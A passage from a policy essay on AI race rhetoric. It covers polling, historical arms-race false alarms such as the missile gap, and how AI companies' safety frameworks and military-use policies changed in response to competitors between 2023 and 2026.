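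| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND, spring 2025 | Importance of American leadership in AI, from 0 to 10 | 72% answered 6 or higher | No |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Importance of American leadership, in words | 43% extremely or very important | No |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Importance of several government priorities | About 80% for human control, just under half for competing with China | No, but people rated both |
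| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards | No |
| Swartz (Change Research), April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority for stricter rules | Yes |
| Goddard (Politico), September 2026 | Slowing down, even if America might fall behind | Split | Yes |

Supporters of the democratic-lead argument could fairly object that even the last two questions understate the danger they fear, permanent authoritarian domination, which is far worse than "falling behind". A question that described that danger would probably get more support for racing. But a fair version would also have to describe how racing could end in war or loss of control, and responses might then depend mostly on which disaster the pollster described more vividly.

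A choice between safety and leadership also leaves out an agreement that would bind both the United States and China. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal Americans and recorded their reactions. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that some conservative men worried that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Engagious was looking for the most persuasive case for safety rules and did not publish the size of its groups, so the results are only a hint about public opinion. They do suggest that some people who cite China as their reason for opposing American rules are really objecting to America being the only country that follows them.

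## Earlier races: the German bomb, the missile gap and biological weapons

The experiments did not include ministers, generals or senior scientists, but in earlier races such people made decisions while believing that they were competing with a rival. Historians can now compare those beliefs with what the rivals were doing.

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl use the German atomic bomb and the missile gap to warn American officials about false claims of a race. They accept that some sprints for new weapons are justified, but worry about what Charles Glaser calls suboptimal arming, a build-up poorly matched to the dangers a state faces.

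### The German bomb

In mid-1942 the leaders of the American atomic programme feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Arthur Compton, who ran the laboratory in Chicago, wrote in June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He assumed that German physicists were as good as his own. The fear also suited him, since he wanted the American programme to go faster.

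The Germans understood that a bomb was possible. But armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists thought it would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. The Germans also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. The two countries drew opposite conclusions from similar science at almost the same time.

Fear of Germany clearly helped start the Manhattan Project, but it is hard to say how much. American scientists became more afraid of a German bomb as their own research convinced them that a bomb was feasible. A country at war might have wanted such a weapon anyway.

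By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German bomb programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any evidence pointed the other way. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress in February 1944 that America was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. That November, the scientists Groves had sent into Europe behind the advancing armies concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos once it was clear there was no race.

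Work continued partly because the project now also aimed to build a bomb to use against Japan. Uncertainty about a German bomb was also convenient for Groves. Wellerstein argues that even a small chance of one was so unacceptable that it could justify almost anything.

Public rhetoric had almost no effect on the Manhattan Project, because the project was secret. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, says that much of this secrecy was mainly meant to keep Germany from finding out. It may have prevented a race, since German officials who knew how much America was spending might have reconsidered their own effort. Poor intelligence explains the fear of a German bomb in 1942 well, but it doesn't explain why work continued in 1944, when the British had correctly assessed the German program and Groves chose not to rely on their assessment. Domestic politics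 mattered little beyond Stimson's briefings.

Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were "surely right" to push for a bomb in 1942, given what they knew. They argue that better intelligence could have delayed nuclear weapons everywhere, because the Soviet Union built its own bomb faster by stealing American secrets.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik. American intelligence had recently greatly overestimated the Soviet bomber force. The Air Force expected hundreds of bombers, but CIA economists worked out from the planes' tail numbers that the factory was making them in batches of five rather than ten. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection, reprints an account by the journalist Fred Kaplan, who writes that Air Force intelligence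 essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept its forecast of 500.

In February 1960 the American intelligence agencies approved a joint forecast, the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. It gave the number of ICBMs they expected the Soviet Union to have on launchers, with a dissent from the Air Force. CIA analysts later established how many launchers there had been:

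| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

US intelligence agencies' joint forecast of the Soviet ICBM force in mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high, even though the agencies had seen no sign of a Soviet crash programme.

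Soviet secrecy made the mistake possible. Foreigners could not travel in most of the country, and American U-2 spy planes had photographed only parts of it. From 1957 Nikita Khrushchev and other Soviet officials made the mistake worse by exaggerating their missile programme, and in June 1959 a CIA paper accepted as fact their claim to be mass-producing ICBMs. This is unusually direct evidence that one government's race talk influenced another's assessment. The CIA also had independent grounds for concern, because the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM.

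In America the Air Force and its allies did the most to promote the idea of a missile gap. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the Soviet Union was testing far more missiles than the CIA reported. Symington, a Democrat who hoped to run for president, took him to see the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. The CIA had counted only six ICBM tests. Lanphier thought this must be wrong, because no country could have 100 missiles ready by 1959 or 1960, as forecast, after so few tests. He was right that the two figures conflicted, but he should have doubted the forecast instead of the count. A committee looked for uncounted tests and found none.

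American secrecy helped prolong the mistaken belief in a missile gap. President Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because an aide had traced the source of the earlier overestimate of Soviet bombers for him, but he would not tell Senator Symington about the U-2 spy plane. After 1958, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation working for the Air Force, saw only the Air Force's figures and did not know that other agencies had lower ones.

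Better intelligence ended the dispute. The first fully successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported in 1961 that the gap was a hoax. That September the United States Intelligence Board's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) cut the estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Belfield and Ruhl quote Daniel Ellsberg, a former presidential adviser, who remembered this estimate as "exactly four" missiles, but that figure comes from the CIA's later analysis. Ellsberg put the American force at about 40.

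The Air Force still believed there were about 50 Soviet launchers, partly because it thought the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy implied a substantial missile force. This reasoning assumed much of what the Air Force needed to prove. But some of the danger was real. The same estimate included 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe.

Bird and Bird write that the Soviet launches of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. Those launches were real, so exaggeration alone does not explain the response. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) says that its estimates "contributed to" the crisis "but they did not cause it", and blames Sputnik and the way politicians compared forecasts of Soviet forces with American plans. The CIA had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though the order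 of events partly supports it.

The Kennedy administration built 1,000 Minuteman missiles even after learning that the missile gap favoured America. As with the atomic bomb, the programme continued after the belief that had helped to justify it proved false. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. It may have been responding to the American build-up, in which case the false alarm helped to create a real gap. But Penkovsky had warned that the Soviet Union would eventually build a large force.

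### Who gains from exaggerating a threat

Threat inflation is easiest to explain when someone benefits from it. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder argues that great powers often adopt aggressive policies that harm them because the benefits go to a few groups, such as arms makers and military services, while everyone else shares the costs. Those groups have more reason to argue their case, and often know more about the foreign threat than their critics do. They also trade support with one another, so the final policy can be more aggressive than any of them wanted, and some come to believe their own claims. Snyder expects this to be worst where a few powerful groups control politics, and less severe in democracies, where opponents can challenge them.

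The missile gap fits the theory in several ways. Convair wanted to sell missiles, and the Air Force wanted money for them. By August 1960, agencies with the same evidence disagreed widely about how many launchers the Soviets would have in mid-1961. The Air Force expected about 200, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so a low estimate suited them. Other agencies discounted their figures partly for that reason, but those figures were the closest to the truth. An interested party can be right, so its motive is a reason to check its evidence rather than dismiss it.

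Self-interest explains only part of the error. Much of it came from shared assumptions and a lack of evidence, before anyone exaggerated. In the February 1960 forecast, the Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was within the range that the other agencies accepted. Kaplan writes that even sceptical CIA analysts, who had no missile programme to promote, were sure the Soviet Union meant to attack America if it could.

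Open debate did not correct the error either, although Snyder's theory might lead us to hope it would. Competition between the parties made the error worse, because the Democrats gained by attacking Eisenhower and he could not publish his evidence.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons. Advisers had told him that the weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons, and that American research might show poorer states how to make them. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but the treaty did not provide for inspections.

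Within about two years the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly developed biological weapons alongside the military's laboratories. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but did not know its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

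American race rhetoric cannot explain this expansion, because the United States had publicly left the race. The Soviet Union did not stop in response, and in 1975 it still had a programme despite its promises.

But Soviet officials also wrongly believed that America was still secretly developing biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to America, wrote that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a cover. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that American intelligence encouraged this belief by feeding the Soviet Union false reports through double agents. Domestic interests mattered too. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, used the military promise of genetic engineering to win support for his neglected field, much as Snyder would predict.

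Secrecy hid the Soviet biological weapons programme from the West and made it hard for the Soviets to believe that the American one had ended. Inspections might have helped with both problems.

The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after America gave up its own. This is better evidence for verification and good intelligence than for racing, and it doesn't show that America should have kept its biological weapons. America still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and nobody has shown that a larger American biological arsenal would have made the Soviet Union stop.

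In 1944 Groves refused to treat a lack of evidence as proof that there was no German bomb, and in 1960 the Air Force took the same position on Soviet missiles. Both were wrong about the threat, but the same caution would have been right about Soviet biological weapons. How much a lack of evidence shows depends on how visible the programme would be if it existed. Hundreds of missile sites are hard to hide because they need railways and huge numbers of workers, but a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory.

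### How far the comparison with AI holds

Belfield and Ruhl apply these lessons to AI because they think software is harder to verify than ordinary weapons. They cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who argues that a country could easily fake an advance in AI and lead others to waste money copying something that doesn't work. They also thought that warnings of an "AI gap" with China ignored America's lead in chips, research and talent. They were writing in 2022, before ChatGPT, and Chinese models have since come within months of the frontier. Their reassurance about America's lead is therefore out of date, though their general warning may still hold.

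Rendall and colleagues directly compare technology companies that lobby on China to the earlier groups Snyder described, which had privileged information and an interest in exaggerating foreign threats. The companies may have an even greater information advantage than Convair did. The CIA could check Lanphier's claim because it had better information about Soviet missiles than he did, but governments often depend on AI developers to tell them what the most advanced models can do.

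The biggest difference between AI and these earlier races is private demand. Only governments bought ICBMs, whereas businesses and consumers pay for AI regardless of what China does. Correcting a false belief about a rival should therefore slow AI less than it might have slowed a weapons programme. Even the weapons programmes continued after officials learned the truth about their rivals, so better intelligence about China probably wouldn't slow American companies much.

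Some mistakes about a rival's abilities are less likely when its products are public. Anyone can test a Chinese model once it is available, and researchers can examine open-weight models in detail, whereas the CIA had no Soviet missile to examine in 1960. Rendall and colleagues add that AI does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But people can learn little from a released model about a better one that its developer has kept back, and nothing certain about what a government intends to do with it.

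AI is harder to measure than missiles. Once the satellites worked, analysts could count launchers, but AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it. Satellites can photograph data centres, but the capability of the models inside also depends on software. Two governments could agree on how many chips each side had and still disagree about who was ahead. Belief in an AI gap might therefore last longer than belief in the missile gap did, because no single photograph could disprove it.

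### How the choice of cases shapes the lesson

Belfield and Ruhl chose two races that turned out to be false alarms, so their cases could hardly have shown that alarm is sometimes right. The Soviet biological programme supports the opposite lesson, and someone who chose only cases like it would conclude that rivals always cheat. A fuller set would include at least these possibilities:

| | The rival was racing | The rival was not racing as feared |
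| --- | --- | --- |
| The state believed in a race | British and German battleships before 1914 | The German bomb, the missile gap |
| The state did not, or underestimated it | Soviet biological weapons | Seldom studied, because nothing happened |

Studying false alarms helps historians separate the effects of believing that a rival is making progress from the effects of real progress, but it cannot show how often alarms are false. To estimate that, historians would need to list the warnings officials gave before anyone knew whether they were correct, and check each one against the archives.

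The surviving evidence is also uneven. America has declassified its missile estimates, so its mistakes are easy to study. The world learned the scale of the Soviet biological programme largely because people defected and the Soviet Union collapsed, and other secret programmes may never have been discovered. Historians also cannot study a race that ended in full-scale nuclear war, so the cases they can examine probably make racing look safer than it is.

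## Race language and company safety commitments

Several AI developers have promised to stop under stated conditions, which General Groves and the US Air Force never did. The developers have revised these promises often. Comparing the dated versions shows when rivals became a reason for exceptions and whether those rivals were other companies or foreign states, but not what executives told one another before they agreed on the wording.

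### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level had its own security and testing requirements. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models whose requirements it could not yet meet. It also said it would manage its finances to be able to afford a pause.

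In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that even if competitors' models posed the same danger, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", but it allowed an exception for an extreme emergency in which "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. This earliest exception covered a hostile state, but ordinary rivalry with China would not have been extreme enough to meet its conditions.

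OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical. It would release only models rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those rated high or lower. The framework made no exception to these limits based on what competitors did.

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The promise had no exception for what competitors did, but each company chose its own thresholds and so decided how strict its promise was. Zhipu's signature suggests that American and Chinese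 developers can at least agree on the wording of a commitment.

### How competitors became a reason for exceptions

In October 2024, Anthropic said in a footnote to version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". A year earlier it had rejected almost exactly this argument. The provision on changing the policy now referred to "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" instead of a rogue state. That actor could equally be OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory.

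The new exception was easy to miss because none of the 11 headings in Anthropic's log of the October 2024 revisions covers it. In the log, Anthropic describes the update as maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and a second version on 4 February 2025. In the second version, the company wrote that some precautions do little for society unless the whole field takes them, and that its adoption of the framework "may depend on whether" other organisations adopted similar protocols. This condition is looser than the one in Anthropic's footnote, because it does not require a rival to have done anything dangerous.

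Meta's definition of a dangerous model includes a comparison with rivals. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe such as a major biological attack. If a competitor's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it. xAI missed a deadline for its safety framework without relying on such a comparison. It published a draft that same month and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

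In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". The conditions were that it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

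The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than a rival still allows it to weaken its safeguards substantially. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 percent of dangerous requests and the rival's block 20 percent. OpenAI could let its own fall to 21 percent and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent this, but it becomes easier to satisfy once the rival's model is widely available, because one more dangerous model then adds less risk. Other companies could also cite OpenAI's lower safeguards as a reason to reduce theirs.

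| Clause | What triggers it | Who decides | What the developer must disclose | What protection remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | A rogue state or similar actor is about to cause global catastrophe | Anthropic's board, after consulting governments | The case for loosening, as far as possible | No stated minimum |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | Anthropic's board, consulting its trust | The overall risk from AI, including its own models | No stated minimum, but Anthropic must press the US government to regulate |
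| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Google | Nothing specific to the clause | No stated minimum |
| Meta, February 2025 (implied) | Other models already make the same catastrophe possible | Meta | Nothing specific to the clause | Limits on releasing models with lesser risks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership | That it is making an adjustment | Safeguards stricter than the other developer's, and no meaningful rise in overall risk |
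| Anthropic, 2026 | Promise to delay applies only if Anthropic clearly leads or all close rivals are careful | Chief executive and safety officer; board and trust must also approve if rivals' risks are central to the case | How it compares with rivals, and how that affected the decision | Anthropic's own safety plans, whatever rivals do |

None of the clauses written since 2024 mentions China or any other country. OpenAI's clause is the most surprising, because a month earlier the company had warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America. DeepSeek, whose R1 was far easier to misuse than American models, would fit OpenAI's description of a careless developer, but so might xAI or Meta. In the month OpenAI published its clause, the Financial Times reported that competitive pressure had led the company to cut the time for some safety tests from months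 to days, and the competitors the newspaper named were American.

These clauses allow companies to relax safeguards in response to competition, which is good evidence that the companies expected racing dynamics. But they do little to show that companies worded them this way because of talk of a contest with China.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with version 3.0. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that all the earlier versions had kept the promise to pause if adequate protections weren't ready. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it wanted to reinforce what had worked and to be more transparent and accountable. It gave a more direct reason in the policy itself.

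The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that developers face a collective action problem: if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

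An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept some promises to delay in a new appendix on competitors. They apply to models the policy calls highly capable, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has "strong evidence" that all its close competitors can contain the risk, it will delay until it matches them. If a single competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

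This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Formal models predict the most pressure to cut precautions in that situation, and the appendix contains no promise to delay there. If even one developer is careless, whether American or Chinese, the case where everyone is careful no longer applies to Anthropic.

The burden of proof has also moved. OpenAI's clause requires the company to confirm that a rival has behaved dangerously before it loosens any safeguards, so uncertainty favours keeping them. The promise to delay in Anthropic's appendix takes effect only if the company has evidence about its rivals, so uncertainty favours continuing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to tell which case applies.

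Still, the rewrite added some constraints. If Anthropic goes ahead on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how much this influenced the decision, and what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must approve the decision. The 2024 footnote required only that the board consult the trust.

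The policy describes foreign states as possible thieves of Anthropic's models and as governments that should harmonise their rules, but not as rivals that Anthropic must beat. Anthropic's chief executive does use the rivalry argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where one of his several reasons against stopping AI development is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

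Commercial competition probably contributed to the rewrite, whether or not race language did. Anthropic cited competition openly, although the admission was embarrassing for a company that had built its reputation on this promise. Fear of China may have strengthened Anthropic's belief that a pause would achieve nothing, since Amodei had argued a month earlier that nobody could make authoritarian countries comply. But competition from American companies was enough to create the problem Anthropic described.

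Two weeks before rewriting its safety policy, Anthropic said it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating research. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could rule that out. It was therefore getting close to triggering burdensome requirements, and might have wanted to loosen them even with fewer competitors.

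### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 policies both include a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required at least enough security to stop foreign governments from stealing such a model. If Anthropic couldn't show it had the required safeguards, it would restrict deployment and further training, unless it used the competitor footnote and publicly acknowledged the risk. In 2026, Anthropic moved protection of roughly this strength to its list of recommendations for the industry. At the threshold, Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, log and monitor all important development work, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish the results.

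The 2026 threshold is met if the pace of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a major reason for the doubling. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would produce two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company had said in a safety document published a day earlier that its newest released model probably had not met it. The statements are compatible because the first is about the company's overall rate of progress and the second is about a single model.

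Even under the old policy, Anthropic might not have had to pause. The 2025 threshold concerned what a model could do, and Anthropic might have argued that no model had reached it. Anthropic also hasn't published enough about its security to show whether it would have met the old standard. But the new policy removed a binding requirement nine months before the company announced that it had reached the kind of situation the requirement was for. The remaining promise to delay probably didn't apply, because OpenAI and Google were so close that Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that nobody else would soon catch up.

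Anthropic slowed down anyway. At the end of November, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), and paused general releases of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). A company can hold back without a rule requiring it to, but a voluntary decision is easier to reverse.

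Competition also limits what outsiders can check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required doubling.

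Readers can't repeat that calculation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". The secrecy may well slow the race, as Anthropic intends, and also protect its lead. But it makes it harder to apply competitor clauses, which depend on companies knowing how capable and careful their rivals are.

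### Can one company's restraint help?

Defenders of conditional promises point out that a company can pause only its own work. If Anthropic paused for a year and its competitors did not, customers and researchers would move to them, and the most advanced models would come from companies that had been less careful. Anthropic would have fewer resources for safety research and less influence over regulation. An unconditional promise to pause could therefore increase the total risk, even if it made Anthropic's own models safer.

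Amodei adds that a successful, careful company can lead its competitors to improve, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. This is his own account, but other developers copied the idea of a safety framework, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on it. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

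The objection is that competitor clauses loosen safeguards when safeguards matter most, which is when a dangerous capability is near, competitors are close and some of them are reckless. Developers give up little by taking precautions when competitors are far behind or equally careful. If every developer has a competitor clause, each can wait for another to move first and then say that its own contribution to the risk is small. Each could be right about that while the total risk becomes very large.

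The rewrite also creates a problem of trust. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. An employee who joined Anthropic because it had promised to pause can't easily undo that choice. Other companies may also trust Anthropic's remaining promises less, which would make a joint agreement harder to reach.

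The defence is right that an unconditional promise isn't automatically stronger, because a company that expects to miss a strict requirement can redefine it. In May 2025, while its pause commitment was still in force, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with regular access to its models, and put the standard into effect eight days later. Its stated reason was that these insiders did not add much to the risks in question. It did not cite competitors.

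But the argument about total risk supports a narrower exception than the one Anthropic wrote. Anthropic could have promised to pause unless it had strong evidence that pausing would make the world more dangerous, and asked an outside body to judge that evidence. That promise would still have accounted for careless competitors, but Anthropic would have had to pause when the evidence was unclear. The trust's power to block a decision based on rivals' risks partly provides this kind of review, though the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance.

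### Promises that companies kept or strengthened

In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections for its model Claude Opus 4 before it was sure the model needed them. It was following a cautious rule in its safety policy, while OpenAI and Google were competing closely with it. In 2024 it had admitted several small breaches of the policy, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

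Google DeepMind broadened its framework in September 2025, adding harmful manipulation to its list of dangerous capabilities and extending safety reviews to some models used only internally. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. On 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met a goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months early. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and Europe, and said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

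The companies did all this while describing AI as a race, so race language does not prevent every improvement in safety. However, these improvements mostly involve testing, reporting and security. They take money and staff time but, unlike the promise Anthropic gave up, they don't require a company to let a rival overtake it.

### Limits on military use

AI companies have also relaxed limits on military use, and here they were much more likely to mention foreign states.

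OpenAI acted first and said the least about rivals. In January 2024 it removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. It told The Intercept, which had noticed the edit, that it wanted rules that were easier to remember and apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission. It was already working with the Pentagon's research agency on cybersecurity. OpenAI didn't use race language in that explanation. That December, it agreed to help the weapons company Anduril defend against drones, and Anduril's announcement described an accelerating race between America and China. The race argument had no visible role in the January edit, but it helped to justify the Anduril partnership.

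In November 2024, Meta made an exception to its ban on military use and opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, argued that America and other democracies would benefit if American open models succeeded over Chinese ones. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older Llama model. The report was politically dangerous for Meta because it gave its models away, and offering them to the Pentagon was an obvious response. China probably influenced the timing, as much because the report threatened Meta's reputation in Washington as because China threatened America's lead. But arranging access for so many contractors must have taken longer than three days.

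Google's change was the most explicit. In 2018, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. It removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. In a blog post that day, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, described a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They also said AI had become a general-purpose technology since 2018. Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law, but no longer ruled out particular uses.

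Hassabis and Manyika may have meant what they wrote, but Google's commercial interest in defence work predated their public explanation. The company had been competing for such work for years, and in 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Hassabis and Manyika used language about democracies to justify the change, but there is no good evidence that this language caused it.

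Anthropic, which argues more often than most companies that democracies should lead in AI, refused to go as far. It had supplied Claude to the Pentagon under a contract worth up to $200 million, with bans on using it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. He also argued that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that might not do what people intended.

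The Pentagon argued that it had no plans for illegal surveillance and that an elected government, rather than a supplier, should decide how to use lawful tools. Amodei answered that he wanted to help democracies defeat their autocratic adversaries, but that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons without people. He refused to drop the limits. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related measure.

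OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. This supports the claim that one company's restraint just sends the customer to a competitor. But OpenAI said publicly that its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which it might not have done if Anthropic had quietly given way. Critics doubted that OpenAI's wording was as strict as Anthropic's.

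Both sides of the dispute believed that America had to stay ahead of authoritarian rivals, but they drew different conclusions from that belief. Hegseth took it as a reason to remove limits, while Amodei took it as a reason to supply the military but keep two of those limits. In the same week that the dispute came to a head, competitive pressure led Anthropic to drop its general promise to pause, but the company kept other commitments even though doing so hurt it considerably.

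### Which rivals the companies named

| Date | Commitment | Change | Developer's own explanation | Rival named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | OpenAI's ban on military use | Removed; ban on developing weapons kept | Clearer rules; some national security work fits the mission | None |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's required safeguards | May fall if another developer is careless | Its own added risk would be small | Other developers |
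| November 2024 | Meta's ban on military use of Llama | Exception for US defence users | Democracies gain if American open models succeed | China |
| February 2025 | Google's weapons and surveillance pledge | Removed | Democracies should lead; AI is now general-purpose | Unnamed foreign states |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind's safety framework | Adoption may depend on others | Some precautions work only if the whole field takes them | Other developers |
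| April 2025 | OpenAI's required safeguards | May change if another developer is careless | The risks may have changed | Other developers |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's security standard | Excludes sophisticated insiders | They add little to the relevant risks | None |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind's safety framework | Covers more risks and some internal use | Better understanding of the risks | None |
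| February 2026 | Anthropic's promise to pause | Replaced by narrower, conditional promises | A pause by one company could make the world less safe | Other developers |
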